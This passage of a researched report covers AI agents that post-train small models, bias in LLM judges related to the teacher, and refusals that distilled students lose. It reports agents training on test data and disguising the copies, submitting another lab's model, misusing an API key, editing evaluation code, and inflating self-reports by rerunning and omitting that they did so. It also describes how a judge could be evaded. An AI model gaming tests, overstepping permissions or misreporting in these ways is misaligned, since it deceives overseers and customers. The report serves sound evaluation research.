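| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
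| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The second column of scores comes from the same untrained models, prompted with a few worked examples and without the chat format that the main test requires. Those changes alone raised the average to 18.1%, which makes the agent's work look less impressive. If the function-calling test were left out, the untrained models would score slightly higher than the ones the agent trained. Much of what the agents taught was therefore probably how to answer in the right format. The science questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score 25%. The untrained models scored 8.5% because they often failed to give a readable answer.

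Agents beat the models' makers most clearly at function calling. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. In graduate-level science, an agent beat Google by 33% to 31%, but a gap that small on 448 questions could easily be chance.

Several things make function calling easy for an agent. A program checks each command against the right answer, so the agent finds out within minutes whether a change helped. The base models fail almost completely at first, but mostly on format, which fine-tuning fixes quickly. The web also has plenty of suitable training data. Finally, the agent needed to do well on only one test, while Google had to make a model that could also chat, reason and refuse dangerous requests. The small model that beat its teacher at pizza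 orders also had only one task to learn.

Competition maths also has clear scores, but formatting answers better doesn't help a model that can't solve the problems. These agents had ten GPU hours, whereas the Qwen team used 1,800 just for the on-policy stage of training its 8-billion-parameter student.

A full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost up to $750 in model fees and up to $840 for the chip, or at most about $57 per student. If the online shop's fixed cost were $57 instead of $21,500, its small model would pay for itself after about 6,000 complaints instead of 2.3 million. This assumes that nobody has to check the agent's work.

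### Current standings and AutoTrainess

In Rank and colleagues' results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 21.4% and GPT-5.4 with 20.2%. The standard deviations are between 1 and 2.5 points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The rise in scores over time is clearer, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later.

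The companies have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do in December 2026. Some newer models are also hard to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate that model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Better instructions can also raise the score. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a set of procedures based on engineers' experience. Before building a dataset, the agent must look at how the benchmark presents its questions. It must use one fixed training program and do a small trial run before a large one. After each evaluation, it must read 15 randomly chosen answers and decide whether the main failures came from the data, the training or the prompt format. It then adds a log entry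 and plans the next round.

With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because the score rose for all four base models. GPT-5.4's gain of 3.7 points is not much larger than the 3-point gap between the two teams' measurements of GPT-5.4 without the procedures (23.2% and 20.2%). Yu's team used a different chip, the H20, which may account for some of that gap.

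Yu and colleagues also removed one group of procedures at a time, using GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-4B. The score was 32.6% with all the procedures and 26.7% with none. Removing only the training procedures lowered it to 20.2%, and removing only those for evaluation or only those for logging and planning lowered it to about 24%. It's odd that removing any one of these groups lowered the score more than removing all the procedures. The procedures may depend heavily on one another, or the results may vary by several points from run to run.

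Later systems divide the work among several agents. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) has separate agents for planning, proposing ideas, building and criticising. It uses AutoTrainess as one of its baselines.

### How the agents broke the rules

Training on test questions was by far the most common violation. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from the science test and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into a script that was supposed to contain invented examples. In one case it added "_custom" to the names of the test's functions and changed nothing else, which made the copying harder to spot. It also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the programming test, possibly by mistake.

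GPT-5.1 Codex Max may also have made an honest mistake. It repeatedly trained on a part of the function-calling benchmark's public files that is labelled "train" but holds the test questions. The same agent beat Google's version of Gemma, and the judge evidently passed that run, since a flagged run would have received the base model's score.

Another violation was submitting someone else's model. After its own attempts produced garbage, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B and explained why in a note in its script.

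One agent misused an API key, a password that gives a program access to a paid service. Rank and colleagues had supplied the key so that an OpenAI model could grade the writing and health answers, and the evaluation script prohibited any other use. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with the key. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. The researchers think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see. If so, the agent didn't knowingly break the rule, but a company paying for the key would still have been charged for the extra use.

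### What the judge could see

PostTrainBench used a judge model, GPT-5.1 Codex, to check each run's code for two violations, training on test data and using a forbidden model. If the judge flagged either one, the run got the base model's score.

In the later round of testing, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination among five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs (14%), eight of them in programming. It did 12 programming runs, nine of them with the three base models other than SmolLM3. None of its flags involved SmolLM3, so if each flag is for a different run, the judge flagged eight of those nine runs. The penalties help explain its low programming score.

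There is only weak evidence for Rank and colleagues' suggestion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. They base it on Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, and *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the results, credits it with the best fully compliant run. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored around 10% and cheated in several ways.

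The true number of violations could be higher. Several agents labelled their cheating in comments, such as one by Opus 4.6 that identified an "EXACT BFCL sample" from the function-calling benchmark. An agent that rewrote the questions and left no comments would be harder to catch. The judge's instructions also don't mention the API key or changes to the evaluation script, although an agent in early trials edited the evaluation software to raise its score. They don't cover a trick by Gemini 3 Pro either, which relabelled its student as a different type of model so that the script would use a more favourable chat format. Gemini reported this in its final message.

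The judge may also have flagged violations where there were none, because it had to count unclear cases as violations. It is also closely related to some of the agents it judged, a problem the next section examines.

The penalty itself is mild. Suppose that honest training would bring a student to 30%, cheating would bring it to 70%, and the base model scores 13%. If the judge catches a share p of cheats, the average score from cheating is:

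13p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 57p

That is more than 30 unless p is above 0.7, so the judge would have to catch over 70% of cheats for honesty to be the better choice. An agent whose honest attempts have all failed, like Kimi K2.5, loses nothing if it is caught.

### Does the benchmark invite cheating?

It's fair to object that this set-up encourages violations. The instructions tell the agent to get the highest possible score on a named public test and never to ask the user for feedback, and the agent can easily download the test questions. If so, the results show what happens under a badly designed incentive and are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in ordinary work.

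But real developers face similar incentives. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that AI companies promote new models with benchmark scores, which customers then use to choose what to buy. Test material also leaks into real training data, and these leaks need not be deliberate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using a coding test it had released, partly because of such leaks.

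Many practices also fall between honest training and cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on test data, which is wrong, from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test to prepare a model for it. They consider training on the test task legitimate and increasingly common, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

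The two agent studies differ on what counts as contamination. Opus 4.6 looked at which function-calling questions its student got wrong and wrote new examples to fix those errors. Rank and colleagues list this as contamination. Yu and colleagues encourage something very similar in their procedures, and they present as a success an agent that wrote new health examples to address its student's failures.

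The reply is a sound defence of the benchmark's realism. The agents had explicit rules and often restated them correctly, but in some runs they broke them under pressure that any company could create by accident. The reply doesn't show that the scores are reliable, because an agent that can consult the test throughout its work will fit the student to that test to some extent, even if it obeys every rule. The shop can avoid this by keeping its test complaints on a computer the agent can't reach.

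### When the agent reports its own results

PostTrainBench calculates each score itself, but in ordinary work the agent would probably report its own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, relied on such reports. The test was also harder than PostTrainBench because agents had to invent a training technique rather than apply known methods. Their technique had to be as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

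Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. With similar training times, and excluding the gains from the reruns described below, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying existing methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

Both models' reports made their work look better than it was. When the models couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Because scores vary by chance, this can raise the reported score even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation between runs is two points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above the true level. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.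 Both reports also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or were based on existing work.

Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating or confusion. Either way, the researchers had to check every result themselves. They noticed the problem because they had transcripts of the models' work. A customer who received only the trained model and a report would not have those transcripts.

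Newer models seem to have learned about the original paper in training and did better, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, based its method on part of the paper's method and didn't mention this.

### Records for an audit

AutoTrainess requires the agent to log the starting model, data, settings, evaluation method, result and next step after every round. This is a useful start, but Epoch AI's results show why a log written by the agent isn't enough. Software that the agent can't edit should record the run as it happens.

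| Record | What to keep | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | A copy of every dataset, where it came from, and which model wrote any synthetic examples | Whether test questions or close copies of them are in the training data |
| Code | Every version of every script, all commands, and the agent's messages and available reasoning | Whether the agent changed the evaluation, used a key without permission or ignored a rule it had acknowledged |
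| Checkpoints | The starting weights and every saved version of the student | Whether the final model really came from the base model, and whether a repeat of the training gives a similar result |
| Evaluation access | The time, model, questions and score of every test, and all use of paid services | How many attempts the agent made before reporting its best one, and which test questions it saw |

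The AI company Prime Intellect has published much of this for an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The files include transcripts, the agents' notes, reports from monitoring software and a record of every run. They also include the open-weight models' reasoning. With a closed model, an auditor may have only its commands and messages to work from.

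For public tests, Ganhotra also wants the results of leakage checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. The shop can get a better test by having a clerk label several hundred recent complaints after the agent has finished. If the agent reported 95% accuracy but the student gets only 85% of these complaints right, the records should help the engineers find out why.

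## When the judge is related to the teacher: the preference leakage experiments

Labelling several hundred complaints takes a clerk's time, so many developers have a large language model grade the student instead. This judge is often the teacher or a model from the same family, and a model from that family may also have filtered the training data. Suppose the shop's policy is to send "You charged me for a parcel that never came" to billing, but the teacher labels such complaints "delivery". A filter from the same family is likely to accept the label, the student learns it, and a related judge then marks the student's answers correct.

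The harm depends on how many errors the judge misses. If a student repeats the teacher's errors on 8% of complaints and makes no others, its true accuracy is 92%. A judge that misses 20% of those errors leaves 1.6% of complaints wrong and undetected. A judge that misses 70% leaves 5.6%, or 5,600 complaints a month if the shop gets 100,000. If neither judge raises false alarms, the measured accuracy is 93.6% with the first judge and 97.6% with the second.

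The second judge could also lead the shop to pick the wrong model. Suppose another student, trained on the clerk's labels, gets only 6% of complaints wrong, and the judge misses 20% of its errors because the teacher doesn't share them. That student would score 95.2% and rank below the one that makes more mistakes.

Those miss rates are invented. Most researchers have measured something slightly different, which is how often a judge picks one model's answer over another's.

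### The 2025 study

Preference leakage is the increase in a student model's score that occurs because its judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Preference Leakage* and studied three relations: the writer and the judge are the same model, one is derived from the other, or both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

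GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then took two small base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each set of answers. Students with the same base model therefore differed only in their teacher. The three large models then judged pairs of students' answers to 500 difficult questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0. On AlpacaEval, two of the judges rated the same pair of Mistral students as follows.

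| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student:

score = ½ × [(own_A − mean_A) / mean_A + (own_B − mean_B) / mean_B]

For GPT-4o's student, the average of 55.1 and 36.8 is 45.95, so GPT-4o's rating is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the average. For Gemini's student, the average is 54.05 and Gemini's rating is 16.9% above it. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the gap in points between the two judges' ratings, which is 18.3 here.

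Both judges read the same answers, so the gap can't arise just because one student is better. But the gap doesn't show which judge is more accurate, and two judges with the same bias would have a score of zero. Averaged over both benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1% and 1.7%, which could mean that both judges are fair or just that they have similar preferences.

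To test the other relations, Li and colleagues used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between writer and judge | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Each teacher judges its own student | 23.6% |
| Derived, new prompts | The students write data for a second generation, and the original teachers judge it | 22.3% |
| Derived, same prompts | As above, reusing the first generation's prompts | 19.3% |
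| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened over a second generation, so a team that uses last year's student model to label this year's data still shouldn't use the original teacher as the judge. The lowest figure is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker models, and a judge that often picks at random gets a low bias score whichever model it is related to.

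The bias grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. It was usually somewhat larger for smaller students. When the teachers only chose the better of two existing answers for the student to learn from, the score fell to 5.2%. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from training on text the teacher wrote.

Public leaderboards can have the same problem. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, while LMArena uses people's votes. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, though three models are too few to show much.

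### Is the student simply better?

A judge model may often prefer answers from its own family simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily this can look like bias. They collected 9,312 judgements in which models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When bias was measured as how much more a judge supported its own family's answers than other families' answers, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none.

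The researchers then compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 62.0%, and the other judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi's answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, close to what Li and colleagues found for models of one family. The advantage didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took account of human verdicts on 248 comparisons. But the two people whose labels the researchers used agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they read, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

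Results for newer judges are mixed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a study of agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks, reports that judges didn't consistently favor their own family. GPT-5.4 scored its own family's descriptions 10 points lower than Gemini 3.1 did. On a second measure, both judges gave Claude's work 77 out of 100, but each gave its own family 5 or 6 points more than the other judge did. That difference is about the size of the effect in Awuni's experiment, although here it didn't change the ranking.

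DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, come closer to repeating the training experiment. They trained two student models with 8 billion parameters to coach trainee dental hygienists, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of the five judges met the study's criteria for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. But they tested for bias towards the data source by checking whether it grew as the training set increased from 1,000 examples to 3,800, which could miss the bias if 1,000 examples already pass on most of Claude's style. The test also had only 200 cases, and no dental expert has graded any of the answers.

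Sometimes a student really does improve on its teacher. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a search-ranking system that was trained on one judge's scores and tested by a different judge. Under the second judge, the student beat its teacher by 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposed explanation is that the teacher had learned the first judge's quirks and the smaller student hadn't. If the first judge had also tested them, it might have rewarded those quirks.

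### A shared style

Li and colleagues asked the three judges which answers came from their own students. The judges did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. Yet a small text classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Each student's answers therefore have a distinctive style, and a judge can favour that style without recognising its source.

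An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. When a Qwen model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. Having one model rewrite everything makes the answers more alike, which may account for part of the drop. For Llama's and Gemini's students, removing the style lowered the score less, from 18.8% to 14.6%.

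Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity directly and found that, on average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's text as to each token of other families' text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because more predictable text may also be better.

Judges also react to being told who did the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, which left little room for style. The judges' preference for their own work disappeared when they didn't know whose it was. Marking a selection as the judge's own raised its score and marking it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the names is therefore an easy precaution, but it leaves the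 style of the text unchanged.

Style matters little for the shop, because a one-word answer like "delivery" has almost none. It would matter much more if the student wrote replies to customers.

### Shared errors

Many of the questions in these experiments have no single right answer, so we can learn little from the results about factual mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, come closer to studying such mistakes. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than another model's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model.

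The judges were nearly as likely to vote for the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28.3% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance, 20 points more than it gave the others'. Most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies therefore came from judges' inability to grade questions they couldn't answer. Using an unrelated judge wouldn't fix this if that judge couldn't answer the questions either.

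Some of the remaining preference may come from the judge believing a particular mistake. However, Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This suggests that something else, such as style, is also involved.

More capable models don't seem to show less self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues still found more of it in larger models after their correction. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that advanced models were no less biased and sometimes more so.

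Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Roytburg's results suggest that a model that does such work poorly may also judge it poorly, whoever did it.

None of these experiments measured how many of a teacher's factual errors a related judge misses when the student repeats them. The shop could find out with 300 complaints labelled by the clerk. If the student gets 8% wrong, the sample will contain about 24 errors. A judge with a 20% miss rate would overlook about 5 of them and one with a 70% miss rate about 17, so this sample would probably be enough to tell them apart. The engineers could then check which of the errors the teacher also makes. If a related judge misses many more of those than an unrelated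 judge does, and the two catch the rest equally well, the likely cause is that the related judge shares the teacher's errors.

### Tests that don't depend on the teacher's family

The clerk's labels are also the best test of the student, if the complaints are a random sample of recent traffic. The clerk should label them without seeing any model's answer, because a plausible suggestion is easy to accept. DeShong and colleagues propose the same rule for their dental experts. They also propose measuring how often the experts agree with one another, because a judge is unlikely to agree with the experts more often than that.

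Suppose the student makes no errors in 300 random complaints. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Three errors in the sample would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

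This limit applies to the traffic as a whole. If 2% of complaints are in Welsh, the sample will contain about six of them, and even if all six answers are correct, the error rate on Welsh complaints could be as high as 39%. If one complaint in 1,000 is about a forged signature, the sample will probably contain none. The shop has to search its records for such cases and test each important group separately. It should then weight each group by its share of the traffic when it calculates overall accuracy, or the rare cases will count too much.

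The test also becomes less reliable when engineers reuse it to compare versions of the student. If they try ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one makes no errors in 300 complaints, assuming their results are independent. They should use one set of labelled complaints to choose a version and a separate set to test it. They should not use either set in the teacher's prompt, in the training data or to tune the filter.

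Programs can check some answers without a judge, for instance by confirming that an order number exists. DeShong and colleagues also use code for any check against known facts. The shop's program could compare the student's choice with the desk that eventually resolved each complaint. Those records have errors too, because a desk sometimes deals with a misdirected complaint instead of passing it on.

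When only a model can grade the answers, a judge from an unrelated family is safer, but its errors may still be correlated with the teacher's. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models often train on other models' outputs and keep traces of them, so two companies' models can agree because they learned from the same source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, notes that models with correlated errors in effect give a single opinion. Adding such judges therefore helps less than adding independent ones.

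Any judge that compares answers in pairs should also see each pair in both orders. In Awuni's experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did. Asking a judge to be fair is not enough. When Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on comparisons that had human labels, its bias towards related students rose from 17.8 points to 18.3. Estimating the bias from similar labelled cases and subtracting it reduced it to 7.3 points, but this method requires the human labels that the judge was supposed to replace.

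A trial alongside the old system tests the student on the complaints customers send. Both systems sort every complaint for a few weeks, but the shop acts only on the old one's choices. If they disagree on 600 of 10,000 complaints, the clerk needs to read only those 600 to find out which system is more accurate. If the student is right on 330 of them, the old system on 210 and neither on 60, the student is ahead by 120 complaints, or 1.2 percentage points.

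The complaints on which both systems agree don't affect that difference, but both can make the same mistake on them. This matters most when the old system is the teacher, because every error the student learned from it will then count as agreement. The clerk should therefore also read a random sample of the complaints on which they agree. The shop can then let the student handle a small share of real complaints, such as 5%, and count how often a desk has to pass one on.

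## Refusals that students fail to learn or lose

A student that only sorts complaints among three desks can't give anyone dangerous advice. If the shop trains another student to write replies to customers, accuracy tests won't show whether it would also help someone make a poison. Large commercial models usually refuse such requests, but several experiments have found that their students often don't. Developers can easily miss this because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out, evaluations of distilled models focus on the abilities they keep and not on whether they remain safe.

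### Why refusals don't carry over

Models mostly learn to refuse late in their training, when developers reward them for declining harmful requests. A base model hasn't reached this stage, so it rarely refuses, and it will learn to only if the teacher's examples include refusals. A chat model has already learned to refuse, but can lose that behavior in further training.

Suppose a shop trains a small chat model on 10,000 replies to real customers. Hardly any customers ask for anything harmful, so nearly every example shows a helpful answer, which pushes the student towards answering every message it gets. Training also changes weights that the student uses to refuse. The loss measures only how well the student reproduces the examples, so it doesn't rise if refusals become rarer.

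Adding refusals to the training data may not teach a student when to refuse, because a refusal doesn't contain the judgement behind it. If a teacher declines to explain how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, the student might learn something about danger, or it might only learn to apologise when it sees the words "poisonous gas". In the second case, it would turn away a parent who asks which products to keep apart to avoid making poisonous gas, and it might still answer harmful requests about other subjects.

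DeepSeek's students had little chance to learn that judgement. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts, but there is no record of similar training for the students. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distillation from R1 made the original model less safe in every test.

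Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom got more mixed results in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They compared all six students with Qwen and Llama chat models of the same sizes. Four students were worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the 14B student had the largest drop, from 91.6% to 81.9%. But when asked risky questions directly, four of the six students gave harmful answers less often than the chat models. The other two gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, compared with 0% for the chat models.

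The comparison is also imperfect because DeepSeek started at least two of the students from base models rather than from the chat versions that the team tested. Those students may never have learned to refuse, instead of losing that behavior in training.

### A teacher's refusals in ten languages

Models tend to refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this by using a safer teacher to teach refusals directly.

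The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, including English, Arabic and Hindi. The researchers fine-tuned three small chat models on its answers and tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training. The first column of results also includes English.

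| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

Gemma's rate rose to between 19% and 22% in all five training runs, and Qwen's rose consistently too, but by less. Llama's rise could easily be due to chance, since its four runs ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%. So the evidence shows that two of the three students became less safe, although the paper describes a decline in all three. Larger students also became less safe. The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

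The result is probably not due to the judge and the teacher both being OpenAI models. If GPT-4o, the judge, had rated the teacher's style more highly, the trained students would have looked safer than they were.

Part of Qwen's rise in unsafe answers is less alarming because it reflects greater fluency in Swahili. Before training, 87% of the model's Swahili answers were invalid, and it was too incoherent in the language to be much use to anyone, including people with harmful aims. After training, invalid answers were rarer and unsafe ones more common.

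### Which causes the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. First, many of o1-mini's answers discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing, which may have made it harder for the students to learn when to refuse. A judge model classified 33% of the answers as these "boundary" cases, 57% as simple refusals and 10% as neither. Second, the students may have amplified the teacher's own weaknesses. Third, training on a narrow task may have erased earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

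The researchers ran a separate experiment for only the first cause. When they trained the students again on simple refusals alone, the unsafe rate fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both lower than before any training. Gemma's fell to 12.0%, still more than twice its original rate.

This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary answers. The researchers removed about 12,000 examples, including the 2,700 in neither group. That category includes answers that complied with a harmful request, so they may also have removed some of the teacher's failures. The second run also used 43% fewer examples, and there was no comparison run with 12,000 examples removed at random.

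The second cause is conjecture. Zhang and colleagues cite the teacher's 3.1% unsafe rate but don't trace any student's mistake to one of the teacher's. The idea is plausible, because *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so when the student relies more on the teacher.

The researchers consider forgetting the most important cause, because all three students got worse at school mathematics. Llama's score, for instance, fell from 70.4% to 62.6%. But after training on simple refusals, Llama scored even lower, at 61.5%, and its unsafe rate more than halved. A general loss of ability therefore can't be the whole explanation.

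Despite these safety gains, the 16,000 examples of refusing could also have taught the students to decline harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The study didn't test for this. Every prompt in the safety test was harmful, so a student that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The students still answered mathematics questions, so they didn't refuse everything.

### The format of the training examples

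Software usually wraps a chat model's input in a template, a set of special markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether using this template in training affects safety. They distilled an 8B Llama model into a 3B one, a 9B Gemma model into a 2B one and a 7B Qwen model into a 3B one. All the students were chat models that already refused many harmful requests.

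The training data consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. The students learned partly from reference answers and partly from the teacher's probabilities, either with the chat template or in plain text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the students complied with on two benchmarks, both of which used the chat template.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | After plain-text training | After training with the template |
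|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Training with the template did more damage in all six comparisons. Distillation itself may not be the main cause, since Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was slightly higher, at 53.2%, when it was fine-tuned on the same examples without a teacher. Llama was an exception on HarmBench, where its rate was 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

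Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model's refusals depend partly on the template's markers, and that training on thousands of helpful answers in the same format weakens this connection. Their measurements of the models' activations fit this idea. They took the difference between each student's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and compared the direction of that difference before and after training. The similarity, where 1 means the direction didn't change, was between 0.97 and 0.99 after plain-text training, but only 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the template.

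Training on plain text looks much less protective when the test is also in plain text. In that test, it raised Qwen's SORRY-Bench rate from 44.9% to 57.7% and Gemma's from 19.9% to 41.0%. Much of the damage seems to have occurred in the training format, where the standard test couldn't detect it. The shop might still benefit from plain-text training if its software always applied the chat template.

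Training on plain text kept students safer, but it improved Gemma's answers less. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely answers match reference answers, Gemma rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template but only to 23.6 without it. The plain-text students may have stayed safer partly because they changed less, though the researchers argue against this, pointing out that less useful students weren't always safer.

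Another of their experiments leaves the question open. When the teacher and student used different formats, Llama's HarmBench rate stayed between 11% and 14%, compared with 29.8% when both used plain text and 39.8% when both used the template. In these figures, matching the two formats matters more than which format the student uses, though the researchers conclude that the student's format matters most. A teacher that reads the text in a different format from the student may simply teach it less.

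### Safety reasoning and the choice of teacher

If a bare refusal doesn't show the judgement behind it, the teacher can write that judgement out. In deliberative alignment, the teacher receives a prompt and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. A filter removes unsafe answers, and the student trains on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

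Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students. Six teachers were DeepSeek's distilled models, and the seventh was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The table shows, for three of the students, the average percentage of harmful answers across three safety tests.

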